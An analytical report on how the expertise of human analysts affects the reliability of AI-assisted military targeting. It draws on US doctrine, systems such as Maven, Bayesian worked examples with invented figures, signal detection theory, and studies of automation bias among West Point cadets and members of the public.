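# How human analysts' expertise affects the reliability of AI-assisted military targeting

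## How AI tools and human analysts identify military targets

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and with what weapon. Before an armed force strikes a building, vehicle or person, analysts have to establish what or who it is by interpreting photographs, video, intercepted calls and other intelligence. Since 2017 the United States has given part of this work to artificial intelligence, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, names China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain among the countries whose forces also use AI in targeting. The software marks objects in images, scores people and places, and summarises reports. It makes mistakes, and armed forces rely on human analysts to catch them. How many they catch, and how much that depends on their training and experience, matters most when the software mistakes a civilian for a fighter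 or a home for an arms store.

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to a Pentagon official, it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO bought a version for its military headquarters in Europe in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO*, though Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces.

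### From sensor to approval

In a hypothetical case, the United States is fighting an armed group abroad, and a US drone films a truck in a walled yard at the edge of a town. The truck has a long steel frame folded over its cab. Detection software draws a box around it and labels it "rocket launcher", with a confidence score of 0.87. The truck is actually a drilling rig that its owner uses to dig wells for a living.

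An analyst sees the box first and accepts or rejects the label. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, sets out what should happen next. The US Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), an instruction to air units, still follows the same phases.

If the analyst accepts the label, the yard is nominated as a target, and staff open an electronic target folder for the intelligence, planning and legal material on it. Analysts add whatever they can find, in this case an intercepted call in which the owner promises a customer that "the pipes come tonight", and phone records showing he called a known member of the armed group. When the folder meets a set standard, the yard goes on a list of candidate targets.

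The next step, vetting, is the closest the process comes to a second opinion on a target's identity. Intelligence agencies outside the command check whether the object has the function recorded in the folder. But vetting is optional, and commanders do not have to accept the agencies' findings. Commanders request it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve both civilian and military purposes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overstretch the agencies. Somebody therefore has to suspect that the object is easy to mistake before anyone outside the command examines it, and an analyst who sees an ordinary rocket launcher has no reason to request vetting.

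A validation board then checks the candidate target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may open fire). A separate no-strike list records protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, but it is unlikely to include a business such as a well-driller's yard.

Specialists then choose a weapon, and certified staff estimate the collateral damage, which is the incidental harm to civilians and civilian property. This estimate assumes the target was identified correctly, so it would count the family next door but not the driller, whom the folder describes as a member of the armed group. A military lawyer reviews the choice of target, and the commander approves, amends or rejects the target list. If the expected civilian harm is high enough, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president instead. Mission planners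 and the crew check the target once more, and they must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

Many people are involved, but most of them work from the folder or a brief that summarises it, so an early mistake about the truck can pass through the later steps without anybody breaking a rule.

Some targets, such as trucks, can move before they are struck. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine provides a faster process called dynamic targeting, which usually runs within the current 24-hour period. Staff find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a means of attack, engage it and assess the result. The same general standards of intelligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know such a target in less detail when they strike it.

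### The three kinds of tool

All the software in this chain consists of decision-support systems, which sort data and recommend targets or actions that a person may accept or reject. RUSI's researchers stress that no single algorithm turns raw data into an approved target. Different tools help with different tasks and fail in different ways.

Developers train object detectors on labelled images so that the models can find similar objects in new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven's training set contains millions of images, and that its display marks possible targets with yellow boxes and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue outlines. The argument for such tools is the volume of imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the satellite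 company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

According to Vision of Humanity, Maven's models also attach confidence scores to possible detections. A score of 0.87 reflects how strongly the image matches what the model learned in training. Analysts can take it to mean that 87 of every 100 such labels are right only if someone has confirmed this by checking many of them under similar conditions. If the training images included thousands of launchers but hardly any drilling rigs, the model may well label a rig as a launcher with a high score.

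A second group of tools scores or ranks people and sites by combining many sources of data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples Israel's Lavender, which rates individuals on data such as phone patterns, social-media links and changes of address, and Gospel, which does similar work for buildings. Such a system might rank the driller high because he travels constantly and talks to many people, one of whom belongs to the armed group, even though nothing in the ranking records a hostile act.

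Language models summarise reports, answer questions in plain English and pick out what deserves attention. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said they can also process thousands of detections and find patterns over time. Anthropic's Claude did this work in Maven until a dispute over terms of use led the Pentagon to order its removal. For the yard, such a model might write: "Site used to store and move rockets; owner in contact with the group." An officer in a hurry could mistake the label, the ranking and the summary for three separate pieces of evidence, even though the summary only repeats the other two.

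Maven puts all of this on one map. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In the same program, users confirm or correct the labels, pick a target, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

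Commanders can use the time saved to think longer about each target, to process more targets, or to cut staff. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000, which implies roughly a hundred times as much output per person. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing, with little about error. Few accuracy figures have been published.

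Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). This leaves open how good the human check is. Wood and colleagues separate tools that process intelligence from tools that nominate targets, because a nominating tool lets people hand over the most serious judgement. They add that both kinds of tool may make the same mistake, but a nomination is closer to a strike. In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

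### Distinction, and why people are harder than tanks

The law of war's rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff quote a two-part treaty test for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

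An enemy tank contributes to military action by its nature, so an analyst or detector that recognises its shape has mostly established that it is a military objective. A school, by contrast, becomes a military objective if soldiers take up position in it and may stop being one when they leave, so an analyst or detector can interpret last month's image correctly and still be wrong about the school's status today.

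Appearance is even less conclusive for people. Soldiers must wear uniforms or other clear markings, but members of many armed groups wear none. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The analyst therefore has to judge what a person is doing and what it means in that place. Two men loading what look like steel pipes onto a truck at night may be moving rockets, or may be working then to avoid the heat. The Joint Chiefs note that targeting databases once held only facilities and now also list individuals and organisations. As a result, analysts now have to make these harder judgements routinely.

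Legal disagreement also complicates any attempt to count errors. The United States reads "military action" broadly, to include objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as well as those used in the fighting. Two analysts could agree on every fact about a fuel depot and disagree about whether it is a lawful target. An experimenter who shows people pictures of tanks knows the correct answers, but the answers may be incomplete or disputed for a man whose status depends on what he was doing, and sometimes on how a lawyer reads the rule.

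### Four kinds of expertise

"Experienced analyst" can mean several things, and a person may have one of the relevant abilities without the others.

Image interpretation is the skill of recognising objects in overhead images by their shape, shadows, tracks and surroundings. For example, a skilled analyst might recognise that a truck with a frame on it is probably a drilling rig rather than a mobile launcher, because the frame carries no launch tubes, a compressor stands beside the truck, and wet grey spoil covers the ground behind it.

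Knowledge of the region and knowledge of its language would each help explain different parts of the folder. Someone who knew the district would know that drillers work there in the dry season, that this man means actual pipes when he says "pipes", and that everyone, including the armed group, calls the driller because everyone needs water. Wood and colleagues point to this danger in software that analyses speech. An expression that is harmless locally may look suspicious to outsiders, and a poorly trained system may misinterpret it too.

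Analysts skilled in targeting procedure know the lists, the standards of evidence, the methods of estimation and when to ask for vetting. Armed forces formally certify some of these skills. Under the US Air Force instruction, the service's intelligence chief oversees programmes that include training and certification in measuring target coordinates and estimating collateral damage, and analysts who do this work must keep in practice. An analyst with both certifications could still target the drilling rig by mistake, placing a bomb within metres of it and correctly estimating the damage to the neighbours. Procedural skill can save the driller if the analyst notices that the case rests on one image, one phone call and a list of contacts, and sends it out for vetting.

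The last kind is knowledge of how AI tools fail, which includes knowing what data a model was trained on, which conditions make it less accurate, what its score means, and which outputs only repeat others. A person with this knowledge may not be able to tell a rig from a launcher, but would know that the detector was trained on few examples of civilian vehicles with masts, and would pass the picture to someone who can tell the difference.

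Task skill is the ability to identify a target unaided, and it consists mostly of image interpretation and regional knowledge. An analyst who has studied imagery for twenty years may have a great deal of task skill but no idea when to distrust an AI tool's detections.

### Errors, and too much or too little trust

The drilling rig is a false positive, a civilian person or object wrongly marked as a military target. If the armed group does have a launcher, under netting in an orchard two kilometres away, and the detector draws no box there and nobody finds it, that is a false negative, a real target missed. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If the software shows only detections that score above 0.9, the rig disappears from the screen, but so does every real launcher that scored 0.88.

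Automation bias is reliance on a machine's output beyond what its accuracy warrants. An analyst may act on a wrong prompt, such as approving the rig because the box is labelled "rocket launcher", or fail to act because no prompt came, such as never searching the orchard. Wood and colleagues describe automation bias as a common objection to decision-support systems, and add that the way a screen presents a recommendation can incline people to accept it. A mistake made with a tool is not automation bias if the analyst would have misread the picture and taken the rig for a launcher anyway. Only a comparison of judgements made with and without the tool can distinguish the two kinds of mistake.

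Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's output more than its errors justify. Suppose the analyst learns about the rig and rejects the next twenty launcher labels, eighteen of which are correct. This protects the two mislabeled civilian trucks but leaves eighteen launchers in action.

Calibrated trust lies between too much trust and too little, and matches how often the tool is right under the conditions at hand. An analyst with calibrated trust might accept a label on a tank column in open desert after a quick look, but carefully check every "launcher" label in a town. Even a careful analyst can only guess how much to trust these labels without a record of how often similar ones proved correct in deserts and in towns.

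## What probability says about adding an analyst's check to an AI's output

An AI tool that mislabels only a small share of civilians can still produce a target list made up mostly of civilians. Suppose an armed force screens the 10,000 residents of a district, 100 of whom are combatants. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The base rate, meaning the share of real targets among everyone examined, is 1%. The tool flags 90% of the combatants, and this share is its sensitivity. It also flags 5% of the civilians, which is its false-positive rate. The list then holds 90 combatants and 495 civilians, because 5% of 9,900 is far more than 90% of 100. Only 15% of the people on it are combatants. That share is the list's precision, and it follows from the other three quantities by Bayes' rule:

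precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same formula to surveillance programs that flag people. Low precision results mostly from a low base rate. The same tool's precision would be 67% if 1,000 of the residents were combatants, but below 2% if only 10 were. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive warning systems with very strict thresholds often have low precision. A tool's precision on a front line crowded with military vehicles is therefore a poor guide for a commander to its precision in a city.

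Two other common figures can mislead here. The tool classifies 95% of the residents correctly, but a rule that called everybody a civilian would be right 99% of the time. The tool's false-positive rate of 5% is easy to mistake for the share of its list that is wrong, which is 85%. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025), a legal analysis of how to verify targets that AI proposes, defines the false-positive rate as the share of non-targets that the system misclassifies, but in several examples it uses the share of flags that are wrong.

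### What a check adds

An analyst now reviews the 585 flags and approves or rejects each one. This example assumes for now that the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When checking every flag, a novice approves 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, while an expert approves 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If the same expert has too little time and approves half the flags unread, that half lets through 45 combatants and about 248 civilians. The half the expert reads adds about 41 combatants and 12 civilians.

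| Who checks | Combatants approved | Civilians approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Novice, every flag | 72 | 149 | 33% |
| Expert, every flag | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Expert, half the flags unread | 86 | 260 | 25% |

The hurried expert does worse than the careful novice. An analyst's likelihood ratio is the share of right flags they approve divided by the share of wrong ones they approve. It is the factor by which the check multiplies the odds that a person on the list is a combatant. The ratio is 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7, for the novice and 90 ÷ 5, or 18, for the careful expert. The hurried expert, who approves half the flags without checking them, approves 95% of right flags and 52.5% of wrong ones, so the ratio falls by nine tenths, to 1.8. With these numbers, the expert falls behind the careful novice after skipping about a third of the flags. Kahn (2025), in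 *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that placing a person in front of a machine does not automatically reduce risk, and skipped checks are one way it can fail to do so. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers approve machine output too readily.

This check can only take names off the list, so the 10 combatants the tool missed stay missed, and the careful expert wrongly rejects 9 more. Doctors face the same trade-off when they retest only patients who tested positive. If the two tests are independent, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false-positive rates (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022, *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*). In the paper's model of COVID-19 testing among 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, confirming each positive rapid test in a laboratory cut false positives from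 2,400 to 48 but raised missed infections from 6,000 to 7,400.

### Skill and strictness

An analyst can approve fewer civilians by telling them apart from combatants better, or simply by approving fewer people. Signal detection theory separates the two. It treats each case as a point on a scale of evidence, on which civilians mostly sit low and combatants mostly sit high, with some overlap. An analyst approves whatever lies above a threshold. The distance between the two groups, in units of their spread, measures discrimination and has the symbol d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups is the criterion, c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas:

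d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct flags that the analyst approves, F is the share of wrong flags they approve, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The novice's d′ comes to about 1.4 and the expert's to 2.9.

If commanders order the novice to approve only the most obvious cases, so that no more than 5% of the wrong flags get through, the share of right flags approved falls from 80% to 39%, because the novice is no better at telling right flags from wrong ones. The list shrinks to 35 combatants and 25 civilians, a precision of 59%. The expert's list has the same number of civilians but 46 more combatants. Strictness can therefore substitute for skill in protecting the district's civilians, as long as commanders accept the missed targets.

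This also complicates grading analysts. A high count of AI errors caught doesn't by itself show that an analyst is skilled, because an analyst who rejected every flag would catch them all. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point about checking in general. A fair test has to include correct flags and count how many of them the analyst rejects. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) explains that signal detection theory, in its usual form, sorts every state of the world into either signal or noise. That works better for identifying tanks than for identifying people whose legal status is in dispute.

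The AI tool also has a threshold, and the setting that works best for the tool alone is usually wrong for the tool and analyst together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed this mathematically for alarms in cockpits and control rooms, and concluded that designers should set the alarm with the operator's workload in mind. Suppose engineers raise the tool's threshold in the invented district until it flags only 1% of civilians. If its ability to tell combatants from civilians stays the same, it now flags 73 combatants and 99 civilians. The expert who had time for only half of the 585 flags can read all 172, and approves about 65 combatants and 5 civilians. At the looser setting, the totals for the same expert were 86 combatants and 260 civilians. An armed force short of expert analysts might therefore protect more civilians by raising the tool's threshold than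 by hurrying the experts, although it would miss about 20 more combatants.

### When the analyst and the AI make the same mistake

The reasoning so far assumes that the expert and the AI make mistakes about different people. Suppose instead that both rely on the same outdated register. The tool flags a building's residents because the register lists it as a barracks, although the unit moved out two years ago. The expert finds the same entry in the file and, seeing nothing there that contradicts it, approves the flag.

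If a fifth of the 495 wrong flags come from stale records that both the AI and the analyst consult, the expert approves all 99 of those civilians and 5% of the other 396. That makes 119 civilians, compared with 25 when the errors are unrelated, and precision falls from 77% to 41%. The novice approves 218 civilians instead of 149, which is less than twice as many as the expert, compared with six times as many when the errors are unrelated. If all the wrong flags come from shared stale records, neither the expert nor the novice removes any civilians.

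The general formula, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, adds a term for correlation to the product of the two error rates:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √[e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the analyst and the AI, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 5% among civilians, 25 civilians are wrongly approved when the correlation is 0, 119 when it is 0.2, and all 495 when it is 1. A correlation of 0.2 would be unremarkable in most statistical work, but here it increases the number of civilians wrongly approved almost fivefold compared with no correlation.

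Elvers and Elrif (1997) found the same tendency in people in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*. Participants did a tracking task while also watching a system for faults with the help of an automatic alarm. The person and the alarm monitored separate, partly shared or identical information. The more information they shared, the worse the pair did at telling faults from normal operation. In the conditions with more sharing, which the researchers thought were probably closer to real life, the alarm was not always worth having.

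Pairing people with machines shows some promise. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected human and machine classifications of 4,800 images with varying amounts of added visual noise. The correlation between a person's judgements and a network's was about 0.4, against about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person is therefore a better check on an image classifier than another classifier, at least for photographs of everyday animals and objects. But the researchers combined the answers statistically, whereas an analyst in a targeting cell usually sees the AI's label first, which may make the analyst's judgement less independent.

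*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), a paper about doctors and language models, argues that it matters who answers first. It cites a trial in which the model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when the model answered after the doctor, but in 3% when it answered first. The paper recommends that doctors record a judgement before seeing the model's, and that hospitals count how often both are wrong on the same case. Such counts need a lot of data. At the error rates in the paper's worked example, a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass the proposed test in 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. A similar audit of targeting would need thousands of identifications that someone had later confirmed to be right or wrong.

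What the analyst looks at may matter more than when. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that researchers treat two tests as independent only if they rest on different biology, such as a tissue examination and a genetic test. In targeting, Wolf similarly distinguishes an operator who reviews the AI's own data and asks whether the result seems right from one who applies a feature the AI has not used. A crude example comes from a disputed press report that Israeli operators checked only that people flagged by Lavender were men. In the invented district, if half of the wrongly flagged civilians were women, that check would raise precision from 15% to 27%, slightly above the hurried expert's result, and anybody could do it. If the software had already learned to give women low scores, the check would achieve almost nothing.

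The same reasoning suggests that some kinds of expertise are a better check than others. An image interpreter who studies the picture the detector has already processed may see more in it than the detector did, but cannot tell from the picture that it is out of date. Someone who knows the district may remember that the barracks in the picture has closed.

### Options that never reach the analyst

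A check can also fail when the software hides relevant information from the person checking. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a commander whose aircraft are running out of fuel when an AI highlights one building on the screen. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander can still see the alternatives. In the triage trap, the software has filtered them out, so the commander can only approve or reject what is left. Teaching commanders to be sceptical of recommendations does not help them consider a target, or a reason not to strike, that they never see.

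For civilians, the most important option the software can leave out is an innocent explanation. Software might label a well-driller's truck "rocket launcher" and discard its second guess, "drilling rig". A skilled analyst with the photograph can still identify the truck correctly, but a commander working from a summary cannot. The argument is therefore strongest for people late in the process.

Talbert's own evidence is a training exercise in which an AI monitored hotel cameras. A man left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst later recognised him by his uneven walk, but only after another sensor suggested he had gone and the analyst rewound the footage by hand. The analyst could not use this skill until something pointed to the right feed. Talbert offers the episode as an illustration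 and gives no figures for how often such cases occur.

Intelligence staffs have always filtered what commanders see, and no commander could read 10,000 files. Talbert accepts that the pressures are old but holds that AI makes them faster and harder to notice. *The Triage Trap* proposes that doctrine specify when software must show rival explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes more time. The added time is substantial, and an analyst who has to weigh three explanations for each of 585 flags is more likely to approve some of them unread. The proposal therefore probably works only with shorter lists or more analysts.

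### When a team beats its better member

On average, a person working with an AI tool does worse than the better of the two does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Measured in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone. That shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as an analyst does when approving or rejecting a flag.

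The average combines two opposite results: where people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Both patterns appeared in one of the experiments, which used the same design and pool of participants for two tasks. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an analyst's skill at the task would improve both their own judgments and their decisions about when to overrule the AI.

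A newer paper by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), makes this less certain. They used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. But teams had no wide lead over people alone in experiments where the people were stronger than the AI, which is where the earlier analysis had found its gains. The two analyses cover different tools, however. The 2026 one excludes simple classifiers, so it bears more on language models that summarise intelligence than on software that marks trucks in images.

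Theory explains part of the pattern. Guo and colleagues derive a level of error correlation above which no rule for combining two team members' answers and confidence scores can outperform the better member alone. Their simple formula for that level is exact only when both members' accuracy is close to chance. The result does not cover discussions in which people and machines arrive at new answers.

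The shortfall matters less for targeting if law or policy requires a person to decide. The AI alone is then not an option, and the relevant figure is the team's gain over unaided people. Accuracy scores also treat a missed combatant and a wrongly targeted civilian as equal errors, so a check that takes civilians off the target list could be worth having even if it lowers the team's score. Both analyses found signs that teams do better when the person and the AI handle different parts of a task, but only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance.

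Neither analysis settles whether training an analyst improves the team. The bird and hotel-review results compare the same kind of participant on an easy task and a hard one, rather than trained and untrained people on the same task.

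## Identification experiments with cadets and the public

The simplest test of whether training reduces error is to give trained and untrained people the same identification task with the same AI advice. Two surveys together come close to this. Members of the public in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and three years later cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. In a separate Australian experiment, trainee officers behind a simulated gun decided whether to shoot. It had no untrained comparison group, but it tested what AI labels added to the trainees' own judgement.

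### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. After each answer an adviser offered an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

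The survey varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether the advice was right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. Because the survey assigned the conditions at random, about half of all the advice was wrong, regardless of what participants had read about the adviser's testing.

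Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, in line with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overestimate how well they understand a subject. They scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1, based on how much the person had heard or read about AI, their experience with programming and AI applications, and their answers to two quiz questions. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice in 20% of trials. The rate rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret the rate in the middle as a sign of automation bias and the rate at the bottom as a sign of algorithm aversion.

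However, switches include both mistakes corrected on good advice and right answers abandoned on bad advice. The curve therefore shows how much people relied on the adviser, but gives little direct evidence of how often that reliance led to errors.

The drop at the top of the scale is also less secure than the percentages suggest. The fitted equation is

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²

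where x is the AI background score and the constant absorbs everything else. This curve peaks at a score of about 0.42 and comes down to 16% only at a score of 1. Nobody in the sample scored above 0.86, where the equation gives about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no AI background at all. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them the fitted curve is still rising. The raw averages put the peak lower, near the mean score of 0.22, and they also fall beyond it, so the hump is probably real. But few people were on its far side, and only 25 of 9,016 got both quiz questions fully right.

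A supplementary result in the paper comes closer to measuring error. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in practice and examined the changes of answer that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Corrections made up about 50% of these changes among people with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. This is the best evidence in the survey that knowing about AI helps people use it well, although it covers only weak performers who changed their answers.

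The evidence also concerns a rather general kind of knowledge. Somebody could score highly by writing code, following AI news and knowing that reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning, but an analyst would not learn from any of this that a particular detector was trained on few examples of drilling rigs.

Participants with more task skill also changed their answers less often. Those who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The best performers followed the well-tested AI adviser slightly more often than the less tested one, in about 20% of trials compared with 16%, while the weakest performers treated both alike. Horowitz and Kahn take the practice score as a sign of self-confidence, since participants saw how they were doing, but people who can identify the aircraft themselves also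 have a good reason to ignore advice.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

Horowitz and Kahn justified using the general public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. A 2025 repeat of the experiment with 236 West Point cadets gives reason to doubt that. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

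| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice, before any advice | 52% | 77% |
| AI background score | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 36% | 59% |
| Men | 43% | 72% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
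| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The main result is that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer less often than civilians in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. After adjusting for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex, the researchers estimated the risk of switching at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets' estimate is based on only 20 errors, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (4.4% to 12.1%), but it is entirely below the civilians' interval of 15.0% to 21.3%.

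Cadets also paid attention to what they read about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made hardly any difference to them whether the adviser was a machine or a person. Civilians in the matched group switched at about the same rate whatever the description. (The study's summary statistics put overall switching at 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets, about double the rates in its comparison of conditions, so the contrast between the groups is more dependable than the levels.)

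The researchers see the cadets' greater trust in one adviser as a sign of calibrated trust, which West Point tries to teach. But both advisers were right half the time, and the cadets trusted one more because of a sentence on the screen that had nothing to do with its performance. In a real targeting cell, relying on such a statement would protect people only if someone had tested the tool under the conditions at hand and reported the results honestly.

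### What the trial counts include

The adjusted risks are about twice the raw ones. This difference seems to come from which trials the researchers counted, since adjusting for age or sex is unlikely to double both groups' error rates.

The 236 cadets each judged five aircraft in the easier rounds, for a total of 1,180 trials. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those trials should have included it. The researchers based their raw percentages on 516. For the 702 civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the researchers used 1,592. These totals appear to cover every easier trial with AI advice, right or wrong. The researchers say they analyzed only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but that would have left only about half as many trials, because advice that is randomly right half the time on a two-way choice contradicts the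 first answer half the time, however skilled the participant is.

If about half of the cadets' 516 trials had wrong advice, their 20 errors come to roughly 8% of those trials. On the same assumption, the civilians' 143 errors come to 18%. These rates almost exactly match the adjusted figures, which cover only trials with wrong advice. The adjustment itself therefore changed very little, and the larger, adjusted figures are the better guide to how often wrong AI advice misled people.

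These numbers probably understate the gap between cadets and civilians, because wrong advice can mislead only participants whose first answer was right. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as they did during practice, about 77% of the cadets' first answers were right and 52% of the civilians'. On that assumption, when the AI wrongly contradicted a right answer, cadets gave it up about one time in ten and civilians about one time in three. These estimates are rough because the time limit may have changed both groups' accuracy.

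The same counting problem affects the study's figure for algorithm aversion more seriously. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that West Point's training reduces automation bias without reducing aversion. But the 229 cases among cadets seem to include every case in which a cadet received correct advice and kept their first answer, even if that answer was already correct. With 77% of first answers right, the cadet would already have agreed with the AI in about 200 of the 229 cases, so keeping the answer is not evidence of aversion. The same would be true of about 415 of the civilians' 718 cases.

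The near-identical percentages therefore do not show whether cadets were more or less averse than civilians. They also do not support the researchers' other conclusion, that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. To measure aversion, the researchers would have to count only the trials in which the AI was right and the participant had begun with the wrong answer.

### Why the cadets did better

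The cadets clearly made fewer of these errors than the civilians, but several explanations fit. The most obvious is that the cadets were more skilled at the task. The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce, despite unlimited time, a guide to the features and feedback after each picture. A person who is guessing has no good reason to prefer their first answer to a trained adviser's. If they switch to a wrong answer, that hardly counts as excessive trust in machines, because following the adviser was reasonable given the information available.

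The regression does not rule this explanation out, even though practice score did not predict who followed wrong advice. The score came from five two-way choices, which measure skill very poorly. If every civilian had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The actual figure was 25, which suggests that about three quarters of the variation in their scores was chance. Adjusting for a measure this noisy removes only a small part of any effect that skill had.

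The researchers favour AI education as the explanation for the cadets' advantage, and the cadets did know more about AI. Thirty-three of the 236 answered both quiz questions correctly, a far higher proportion than in the original survey. A larger share of cadets than civilians also saw many beneficial uses for AI, but on balance the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the civilians agreed. Yet in the regression, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for it. If knowledge of AI produced the cadets' advantage, the background score did not capture that knowledge.

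Cadets also differ from young civilians in other ways. West Point selects its students and trains them to follow instructions and make decisions under pressure. The cadets may have tried harder at a military task than people answering a polling firm's questionnaire, which would explain both their practice scores and their attention to the sentence about testing. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets came from an American academy.

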